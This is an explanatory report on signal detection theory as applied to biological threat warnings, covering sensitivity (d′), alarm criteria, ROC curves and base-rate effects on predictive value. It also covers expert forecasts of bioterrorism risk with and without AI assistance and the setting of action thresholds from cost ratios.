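# Sensitivity and the alarm threshold in biological threat warnings

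## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. It applies whenever a person or device must report whether something is present and could either miss it or raise a false alarm. Examples include a radar operator looking for aircraft, a radiologist reading an X-ray, and a laboratory checking an air filter for a dangerous microbe. The theory splits a detector's performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well the detector's evidence separates real cases from harmless ones. The criterion, or alarm threshold, is how strong that evidence must be to trigger an alarm.

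Warnings of biological threats come from air samplers in cities, laboratories, intelligence analysts and, more recently, the tests and filters that AI companies apply to their models. All of these miss some threats and raise some false alarms, and people usually call for the system to be fixed after a well-known failure. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more threats but also causes more false alarms. Increasing sensitivity can catch more threats and reduce false alarms at the same time, but it is much harder to achieve.

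### One sample, four outcomes

Suppose that a public health laboratory receives a swab of powder from an office mail room and tests it for *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. The powder may contain the pathogen, or it may contain *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a close relative that growers spray on crops to kill caterpillars. The two species share much of their DNA, so a genetic test can react to both. In signal detection theory, the pathogen here is the signal and its relative is noise, meaning harmless background that can resemble the signal.

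The swab holds either the pathogen or its harmless relative, and the laboratory either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. If the swab holds the pathogen, an alarm is a hit and no alarm is a miss. If it holds the relative, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct rejection. A miss leaves people who breathed in spores without antibiotics while treatment could still save them, whereas a false alarm closes an office and leads its staff to take drugs they don't need.

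One swab shows little about the quality of the test, so the laboratory runs many samples whose contents it already knows and calculates two proportions. The hit rate is the share of pathogen samples that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that trigger one. The remaining pathogen samples are misses and the remaining harmless samples are correct silences, so the two rates describe all four outcomes. Readers often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all samples that hold the pathogen. When the pathogen is rare, the share of alarms that are false can be far higher than the false alarm rate.

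The laboratory answers yes or no, but it may base that answer on a score for how closely the DNA in the swab matches the pathogen's. Pathogen samples get different scores because some swabs carry more spores than others, dirt interferes with the reaction, and the instrument itself fluctuates. Harmless samples vary too. If the laboratory plots the scores of many harmless samples, they form a bell curve around an average. The scores of pathogen samples form a second bell curve, centered on a higher score. Either kind of sample can produce the scores where the curves overlap, so no way of reading those scores will be right every time.

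The laboratory picks a cutoff, called the criterion, and raises an alarm for every sample that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of the pathogen curve above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. A lower cutoff raises both rates and a higher one reduces both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time requires the curves to overlap less, either because their averages move apart or because each curve becomes narrower.

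McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter in a National Research Council book on intelligence analysis, applies the same grid to an analyst who must judge whether a country has the materials for weapons of mass destruction, or whether a shape in a satellite photograph is a missile launcher. He adds that the grid works for both detecting what exists and forecasting what has yet to happen, as long as somebody eventually learns the truth. This condition is a serious problem for secret weapons programmes, because if a country hides its programme well enough, an analyst's miss remains recorded as a correct silence.

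### Origins in radar research and psychology

Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to early work on radar and sonar in the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. In the early 1950s, researchers at MIT and the University of Michigan developed the mathematics at about the same time. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, reduced the problem to an observer who receives a voltage that varies over time and has to decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several practical cases.

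Peterson and Birdsall worked in Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wilson Tanner extended their ideas to human perception. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) applied them to people watching for light signals against an evenly lit background. Older accounts of perception had assumed a fixed threshold built into the eye or ear, below which a person noticed nothing. In the new theory, the observer set the cutoff and could move it, for instance when false alarms became more harmful.

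David Green joined Tanner and Swets as an undergraduate, as he recalls in *A homily on signal detection theory* (Green, 2020). He and Swets later wrote the standard book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which had more than 2,000 citations by the end of the century, according to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). Stanislaw and Todorov also estimated that fewer than half of the studies that could use the theory did so. They partly blamed textbooks that described the idea but left out the arithmetic.

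### Calculating d′ and c

An instrument's match score and an analyst's sense that something is wrong have no common unit, so the theory measures distances in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. About two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.

The conversion from rates to distances uses a function called z, which takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) ≈ −1. Smaller proportions give points further to the left, such as z(0.023) ≈ −2. Common spreadsheet programs have the function built in.

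With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the pathogen and harmless curves. The formula finds it by adding the cutoff's distance below the pathogen average, which comes from the hit rate, to its distance above the harmless average, which comes from the false alarm rate. A d′ of 0 means that the two curves coincide, so the evidence is worthless. The formula for c gives the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the averages. It is 0 at the midpoint, negative when the cutoff is lower, which makes alarms more likely, and positive when it is higher, which makes them less likely. Some texts measure the cutoff from a different point. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, measures it from the average of the noise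 (the harmless curve), so the neutral position for a detector with a d′ of 2 is 1 on that scale and 0 on the scale used here.

In this example, a detector has a d′ of 2, the value Stanislaw and Todorov use in their illustration, and only its cutoff changes.

With the cutoff half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint (c = −0.5), the detector catches 93% of pathogen samples and raises an alarm over 31% of harmless ones. Since z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, the formulas give d′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and c = −(1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5. With the cutoff at the midpoint (c = 0), the hit rate drops to 84% and the false alarm rate to 16%, so the detector errs at the same rate on both kinds of sample. With the cutoff one standard deviation to the right of the midpoint (c = 1), hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2.3%. Across the three cutoffs, false alarms per 1,000 harmless samples fall from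 309 to 159 to 23, and misses per 1,000 pathogen samples rise from 67 to 159 to 500, while d′ stays at 2.

Suppose next that the laboratory buys a better assay, which separates the averages by three standard deviations. If the laboratory holds false alarms at 2.3%, hits rise from 50% to 84%. It could instead keep the hit rate at 50% and use the whole gain to reduce false alarms, which would fall from 23 to about 1 per 1,000 harmless samples.

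The cutoff is still two standard deviations above the average of the harmless samples, but c has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because it is measured from the midpoint, which has moved. "The same threshold" can therefore mislead, since it can mean the same c or the same false alarm rate, and these give different cutoffs when detectors differ in sensitivity. A fair comparison of detectors fixes one of the two error rates and compares the other.

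The cutoff can also be described by the strength of evidence it requires. Dividing the height of the pathogen curve at a given score by the height of the harmless curve gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the pathogen is present than if it is absent. For the detector with a d′ of 2, the ratio at the cutoff is 0.37 when c is −0.5, 1 when c is 0, and 7.4 when c is 1. At the loosest of these settings, the laboratory raises alarms over some samples whose scores are more probable without the pathogen than with it. That can be sensible when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Many older papers report the ratio at the cutoff, called β, as their measure of the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because β shifts whenever d′ does.

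### The ROC curve

Each cutoff gives a detector one hit rate and one false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from radar, plots these pairs with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector never sounds, to the top right corner, where it always does. A detector that guesses lies on the straight diagonal between these corners because it raises alarms equally often for pathogen and harmless samples. The better the evidence, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where all threats trigger an alarm and nothing else does.

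The table gives four points on each of three such curves, calculated from the model above.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate, d′ = 1 | Hit rate, d′ = 2 | Hit rate, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |

Each column shows one detector as its threshold changes, and each row shows how the hit rate rises with better evidence at a fixed false-alarm rate. McClelland insists that no point on a single curve represents better detection than another, and that the points differ only in the weight given to misses and false alarms. The point a laboratory should choose depends on the harm each type of error causes and on the base rate.

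Ashby and Wenger prove that the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff. The curve is steep near the bottom left, where only samples with overwhelming evidence trigger an alarm, so hits increase with few added false alarms. Further right, the curve flattens, and each additional hit brings more and more false alarms.

Many reports summarize the whole curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pathogen sample scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one; a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. The AUC is useful because it does not depend on any one threshold, but for the same reason it gives weight to parts of the curve where no laboratory would operate. For example, a surveillance programme that can tolerate one false alarm in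 1,000 samples has little interest in how its assay performs at a rate of one in three.

### Why simpler measures cannot show which part changed

Most public discussion of warning systems uses a single number, and the usual choices all depend on both sensitivity and the alarm threshold. For example, if a laboratory's hit rate rises from 50% to 84%, its assay may have become more sensitive, with d′ increasing from 2 to 3 and false alarms unchanged. Or the laboratory may have kept the old assay and lowered the cutoff from c = 1 to c = 0, which produces the same 84% hit rate but seven times as many false alarms.

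Counting alarms doesn't separate sensitivity from the threshold either. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 pathogen samples and 1,000 harmless ones on an assay with a d′ of 2 at the neutral cutoff. It gets about 243 alarms, 84 of them true. Later, the same panel produces only about 107. An assay with a d′ of 3 and a cutoff of c = 0.5 could explain the drop, with 84 hits and 23 false alarms. So could the old assay with a stricter cutoff (c = 0.7), with 62 hits and 45 false alarms. The more sensitive assay would remove 136 false alarms without losing any detections, whereas the stricter cutoff would miss 22 pathogen samples that the old assay used to detect.

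Percent correct, the share of all samples that the laboratory classifies correctly, depends on both the threshold and the mix of samples, even though it counts both kinds of error. The comparison below shows percent correct for the detector with a d′ of 2 at each of its three criteria, on a panel where half of the samples contain the pathogen and on one where one in 100 does.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate minus false alarm rate | Percent correct, half pathogen | Percent correct, 1 in 100 pathogen |
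|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.62 | 81% | 69% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.48 | 74% | 97% |

The neutral cutoff is the most accurate on the balanced panel. On the lopsided panel, the strictest cutoff is by far the most accurate of the three, although it misses half of the pathogen samples. A laboratory that never raised an alarm would do even better there, with 99% accuracy.

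The fourth column, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, is a measure that medical statisticians call Youden's J. It is useful because it is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect detector, accounts for both errors, and, unlike percent correct, does not depend on the base rate. On the ROC plot, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal. This height varies along the curve, so J changes with the criterion, taking values of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.48 for the same detector. These changes are large enough to reverse a ranking. A worse assay with a d′ of 1.5 has a J of 0.55 at its neutral cutoff, which is higher than the better assay's 0.48 at its strict cutoff. Stanislaw and Todorov list J, the hit rate, the false alarm rate and percent correct among the measures that confound sensitivity with the criterion.

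Confusing sensitivity with the alarm threshold matters in practice. Factory quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty drifts. The remedies for a drifting threshold would fail if sensitivity were declining. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. They disagreed partly because they had different thresholds. Radiologists were afterwards instructed to read all images once with a low threshold and then reread the positive ones with a high threshold.

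### What the model assumes

The calculations so far rest on several assumptions, and biological warnings strain some of them.

The model has two states of the world, and McClelland calls its two-by-two grid "rather simplistic". In the mail room case the states are the pathogen and its relative. A city's health department, however, wants to know whether there has been an attack, and a sensor might pick up anthrax spores from the soil of a cattle pasture. That alarm is a hit if the signal is defined as the organism and a false alarm if it is defined as an attack. The hit rate and the false alarm rate therefore depend on how the signal is defined, and two reports on the same sensor can differ solely because they define it differently.

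The model also requires the evidence to lie on a single scale. A laboratory score is already one number. An analyst who weighs an odd shipment of fermenters, an intercepted conversation and a cluster of sick farm workers must combine these into one overall impression before the theory applies. Ashby and Wenger describe an extension, general recognition theory, for cases where the evidence is not reduced to one dimension.

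d′ measures sensitivity independently of the threshold only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. Pathogen samples might well spread more widely than harmless ones, because some swabs carry a heavy dose and others only a trace. Suppose that the averages are still two harmless-sample standard deviations apart but that the pathogen curve is one and a half times as wide as the harmless curve. Cutoffs that give false alarm rates of 31%, 16% and 2.3% then give hit rates of 84%, 75% and 50%. From these pairs, the formula gives d′ values of 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0. The apparent sensitivity rises as the laboratory tightens its threshold, even though the assay has not changed.

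The unequal-variance version of the theory gives each curve its own width. Converted into z values, the ROC is a straight line in both versions. Its slope is 1 in the standard model, but with unequal widths it is the width of the noise curve divided by the width of the signal curve, here 0.67. Two bell curves of different widths also cross twice. At the far left, below nearly all of the harmless samples, the wider pathogen curve is higher again, so a rule that strictly followed the evidence would also sound the alarm for very low scores. In the example, this second crossing lies more than four standard deviations below the harmless average, where fewer than one harmless sample in 100,000 falls, so a laboratory could ignore it. It becomes a practical problem when the widths differ by a factor of three, as in one of Landy's illustrations.

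It is not quite settled how much of this happens in real data. Measured ROC curves are often lopsided in the way the unequal-variance model predicts, which is why that model is popular. But Ashby and Wenger point out that measured curves also bend the same way along their whole length, as they should if stronger evidence always favours the signal, whereas the unequal-variance model predicts a dip near the top right corner.

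Researchers cannot choose between the versions of the model using a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. The standard model has two unknowns, d′ and the cutoff, so it fits any one pair perfectly. Testing it requires several pairs, each of which is a point on the curve. If an instrument records scores, the laboratory can get these points by applying different cutoffs to the stored scores. With people, researchers ask for graded answers. If an analyst rates each case from 1 ("certainly harmless") to 5 ("certainly a threat"), researchers can count everything rated 2 or more as an alarm, then everything rated 3 or more, and so on, which gives four points.

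The better argument for relying on the model is its record. Ashby and Wenger report that in thousands of applications, changing the strength of the stimulus has mostly changed d′ and left the cutoff alone, while changing the rewards and penalties has mostly changed the cutoff and left d′ alone. The separation is imperfect, but no single-number measure comes close to separating the two as well.

### Rates of 0 and 1

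A good detector tested on a small panel may make no errors of one kind, which leaves d′ without a usable value. If a laboratory tests 50 harmless samples and gets no false alarm, for example, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. The common corrections assume that a larger panel would eventually have produced an error. The most common one replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of samples, and a rate of 1 with 1 minus that amount, but it gives biased estimates. Landy recommends another, from a 1995 paper by Hautus, which adds half a case to each of the four outcomes whether or not a rate is extreme. This changes d′ very little when the rates are moderate. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, d′ goes from 1.17 to 1.15.

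When a rate is extreme, the correction largely determines d′. If the assay detects 42 of 50 pathogen samples and raises no alarm over 50 harmless ones, adding half a case to each count gives a d′ of 3.3. If the laboratory had run 500 harmless samples, again without a false alarm, the same formula would give 4.1. The difference comes entirely from the number of harmless samples. A short trial with no false alarms therefore gives only a lower bound on a sensor's sensitivity.

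### The other meaning of "sensitivity"

In medicine, and in much of the literature on biological sensors, "sensitivity" means the hit rate. "Specificity" is the share of harmless cases that trigger no alarm, or 1 minus the false alarm rate. In the medical sense, the detector with a d′ of 2 has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69% at its loosest setting, and a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% at its strictest. Moving from the strictest to the loosest setting could correctly be reported as a large gain in medical sensitivity, even though d′ stays the same. In this report, "sensitivity" always means d′.

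## How rare threats multiply false alarms

Laboratories measure a detector's hit and false alarm rates on samples with known contents. Officials who receive an alarm from the field instead want to know the probability that the threat is real. This probability, called the predictive value, can be very low when threats are rare, even for a very good detector.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the rule is a single multiplication:

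odds after the alarm = base-rate odds × H/F

An alarm goes off for a share H of real threats and a share F of harmless cases. The ratio of true alarms to false ones is therefore the ratio of threats to harmless cases, multiplied by H/F. Dividing the ratio of true to false alarms by one plus that ratio gives the probability that an alarm signals a real threat.

An alarm multiplies the odds that a sample holds the pathogen by the alarm's likelihood ratio, H/F. The detector with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of c = 1 has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%, so its likelihood ratio is about 22. If 1 sample in 100 holds the pathogen, an alarm raises the odds from 1/99 to 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The table shows results for the same detector on a million samples at three base rates.

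| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 22,500 | 18% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 22,700 | 2.2% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 22,700 | 0.2% | 2 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all of the samples are harmless in every row. True alarms fall tenfold from one row to the next. The assay and cutoff are the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the bottom one could easily conclude that the test was bad.

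The factor of 22 is an average over every score above the cutoff. A sample that barely clears the cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 7.4, while one that scores four standard deviations above the harmless average has a ratio of about 400. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a real threat is 0.7% for the first sample and 29% for the second. A laboratory that reports only "alarm" leaves out this difference.

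The formula also shows why the false alarm rate matters so much when threats are rare. This detector's hit rate can at most double, from 50% to 100%, but its false alarm rate can fall a hundredfold or more. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the assay with a d′ of 3 raises the predictive value from 2.2% to only 3.6% if the laboratory uses the whole improvement to increase hits, but to 27% if it uses the improvement to reduce false alarms.

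McClelland illustrates the effect of base rates with a drug test. A company believes that 2% of its employees use drugs, and it screens 1,000 of them with a test that has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The test's d′ is 3.3, and McClelland notes that physicians diagnosing appendicitis do much worse. The test catches 19 of the 20 drug users, but it also flags 49 of the 980 other employees. Of the 68 people who test positive, 19 (28%) use drugs.

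False alarms outnumber hits only when the false alarm rate F is larger than the hit rate H multiplied by the base-rate odds. In the drug test, false alarms and hits are equally common when F is 1.9%, which a better test might achieve. For biological attacks, F would have to be far lower. McClelland concludes that systems for spotting terrorists among airline passengers will inevitably raise many false alarms for each real detection. That holds for tests with error rates of a few percent, but not for every possible test.

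### A hypothetical network of air sensors

Suppose that a country runs 600 air samplers and tests one filter from each every day, or 219,000 filters a year. The assay raises a false alarm on 1 harmless filter in 100,000. An attack happens once in 50 years and contaminates one filter, which the assay detects 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the record of BioWatch, a real American network, comes later.

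The network produces about 2.2 false alarms a year (219,000 ÷ 100,000) and 0.016 true alarms a year (0.8 ÷ 50), or one true alarm every 62 years. That is about 137 false alarms for each real one, so the predictive value is 0.7%. It is this low even though the detector is very sensitive, with a d′ of 5.1 implied by its 80% hit rate and false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, false alarms would have to be as rare as true ones, at 0.016 a year. That requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 14 million samples, which an assay with a d′ of 6.1 would achieve while still detecting 80% of attacks. Raising the cutoff on the existing assay would also give even odds, but it would reduce hits as well as false alarms. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 28 million, and the assay would then detect only 39% of attacks.

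These figures assume that the bell curves hold more than five standard deviations from the average, where nobody has data. At such low rates, mislabelled tubes or contaminated benches may cause more false alarms than the assay itself. It would also be very hard to prove that a network had reached the target. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 1 in 14 million, the operators would need to test about 41 million harmless samples without a false alarm, which would take this network nearly 190 years.

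### How often biological attacks happen

The rate of one attack in 50 years was an assumption, and the true rate is very uncertain. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in a 2025 book on pandemic preparedness, reviews the short record of attacks by non-state actors. The Rajneeshee cult infected 751 people with salmonella to influence a local election. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but harmed no one with them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the likely sender worked in a biodefence laboratory. The rest are mainly abandoned projects and small attempts with toxins. The deadliest known attacks were by a state, Japan, which killed at least tens of thousands of people in China during the Second World War.

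Researchers who divided the number of known events by the years they covered found between 0.68 and 1 bioterrorist event a year, 34 to 50 times the rate assumed for the sensor network. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers count as an event. In the chapter's example, a letter containing razor blades with supposedly infected blood on them could be an attack or merely a threat. Several releases on the same day could be one event or many. Most importantly, the typical bioterrorist attack kills nobody, so the average rate gives little guidance about the rare attack that kills thousands. The chapter calls all the available estimates "extremely tentative".

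Because there are so few cases to count, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 78% held doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

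The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

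Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then imply a risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A newer survey did not find that increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels, and the newer one also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion and explicitly included laboratory accidents. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of "if AI could do this" forecasts, because people may not raise their estimates when the condition comes true.

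Estimates in the newer survey also varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The survey accompanied a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. After respondents learned that AI had made no significant difference, the median among the 65 who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimates to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

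*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Its model multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would spread. The result is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

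Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps plan attacks. Without new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The number of people capable of an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. These numbers are not independent of the 2025 survey, because Righetti co-wrote it and used its answers as an input.

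Other forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers accidents and attacks up to 2030, including epidemics among people, animals and crops, but only those caused by an engineered organism. The consensus in late 2025, listed on the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, was 7%, or a little under 2% a year. An earlier tournament, described by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, asked about a catastrophe from engineered pathogens before 2100. Superforecasters gave 1% and biosecurity experts 3%, both well below 0.1% a year. The most recent panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026 but asked about AI catastrophes of every kind, so it gives no separate figure for biology.

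Experience will not settle these disagreements soon. The chance that 50 years will pass without an event is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 0.03%, so such a period would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Errors in forecasts of shorter-term risks can be easier to see. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

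### Predictive value across the forecasts

The next table shows how much the choice of forecast would change the meaning of an alarm from the hypothetical network. Every row uses the same detector, which has a d′ of 5.1 and gives 2.2 false alarms a year.

| Chance of an attack in a year | Origin of the figure | Predictive value | False alarm rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lower quartile in Parry and colleagues | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 5.5 billion |
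| 0.3% | Median in both surveys | 1 in 910 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1.5% | Median expert in 2025 if AI matches virologists | 1 in 180 | 1 in 18 million |
| 2% | One attack in 50 years | 1 in 140 | 1 in 14 million |
| 13% | Top of Righetti's range with AI help | 1 in 22 | 1 in 2.1 million |

The forecasts cover epidemics anywhere in the world, whereas air samplers in one country would detect only nearby releases, including releases of anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. The table therefore shows how much the uncertainty about the base rate matters, but it is not an estimate for any real network. Even at the highest base rate in the range, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

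When attacks are this rare, the predictive value is almost proportional to the base rate, so a fivefold increase in risk makes an alarm about five times as likely to be true. Someone unsure of the base rate should therefore use the average of the plausible values. If 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% seem equally likely, the average is 0.44%, nearly 50% higher than the middle value. Even a small chance that the base rate is high can therefore raise the predictive value noticeably.

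The base rate also changes with circumstances. Suppose an intelligence report puts the chance of an attack in the coming week at 10%. The network would produce, on average, 0.042 false alarms and 0.08 true ones that week, so an alarm would have a 66% chance of being real. The same alarm in an ordinary week would almost certainly be false.

### What a low predictive value does not show

A sensitive detector can have a low predictive value when the pathogen is rare. A poor detector with a d′ of 1, a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 16% would have a predictive value of 76% if half of its samples held the pathogen. The hypothetical sensor network has five times the d′ but a predictive value below 1%, because far fewer of its samples hold the pathogen.

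An alarm is useful even when it is probably false. It raises the probability that a given filter held the pathogen from about 1 in 11 million to about 1 in 140, an increase of nearly 80,000 times. It also narrows the search from 219,000 filters a year to two or three, few enough for a laboratory to examine closely. Whether a probability of 0.7% also justifies closing a station or handing out antibiotics depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one.

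The share of unflagged samples that are harmless is an equally poor guide to a detector's value. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector with a d′ of 2 and c = 1 misses half of the threats, yet 99.95% of the samples it doesn't flag are harmless, because nearly all samples are harmless to begin with.

Bayes' rule also applies to a second test, with the odds after the alarm as the new starting point. Suppose the laboratory retests each suspect filter with a different method that has an H/F of 1,000. The odds go from 0.0073 to 7.3, so a filter that tests positive both times has an 88% chance of holding the pathogen. This calculation holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a harmless soil bacterium sets off both tests, the second positive result adds almost no evidence.

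## Setting the threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Signal detection theory gives a formula for the criterion based on the base rate, d′ and the cost ratio, which is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm.

### The action threshold

Let q be the probability that the threat is real once all the evidence is in. An official who raises the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of the alarm is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. An official who stays silent is wrong with probability q, so the expected cost of silence is q times the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

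q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

With R for the cost ratio, this becomes q/(1 − q) > 1/R, which is the same as

q > 1/(1 + R)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the official should act when the chance of a real threat is above 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.1%, so an alarm from the hypothetical sensor network, with its 0.7% chance of being real, justifies closing a station.

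The cost of a miss or a false alarm is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the right decision. *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) describes a task in which sheltering from a tornado costs 90 points whether or not the tornado comes, and a tornado that strikes an unsheltered person costs 1,000. A miss therefore costs 910 points more than a hit, and a false alarm costs 90 points more than correctly not sheltering. The ratio of these costs is 10.1, so people should shelter when the chance of a tornado exceeds 9%. Likewise, the cost of missing an attack is only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If a release would kill 500 people without an alarm and 300 with one, the miss costs 200 lives.

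*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces doctors' version of this rule to 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the "therapeutic threshold". According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. An example from the National Academies measures both errors in years of life. If early detection of a cancer adds half a year and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, the ratio is 10 and the action threshold is again about 9%.

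### From the action threshold to the criterion

A laboratory needs to know which scores push the probability over the action threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The alarm is worth raising when those odds exceed 1/R, so the likelihood ratio must satisfy

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] ÷ R

Landy derives this rule for an ideal observer. The right-hand side is the best value of β, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff. The rule is the action threshold rearranged, so the two forms always give the same decision. If p is 1 in 10,000 and R is 1,000, then β is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. A sample with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 1,000, which is the action threshold of 0.1%.

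The last step is to find the score at which the likelihood ratio equals β. At a distance x above the midpoint, the height of the pathogen curve is proportional to exp[−(x − d′/2)²/2] and that of the harmless curve to exp[−(x + d′/2)²/2]. When one divides the first by the second, the squared terms cancel and leave exp(x·d′). At the cutoff x is c, so ln β = c·d′, and the best criterion is

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d′

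The base rate and the costs appear as separate terms, and they usually move the criterion in opposite directions. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are so rare that screeners should demand strong evidence, yet missing one would be so bad that they should accept weak evidence. For rare threats, only the product of p and R matters, so a threat that is ten times rarer and ten times more harmful calls for the same criterion.

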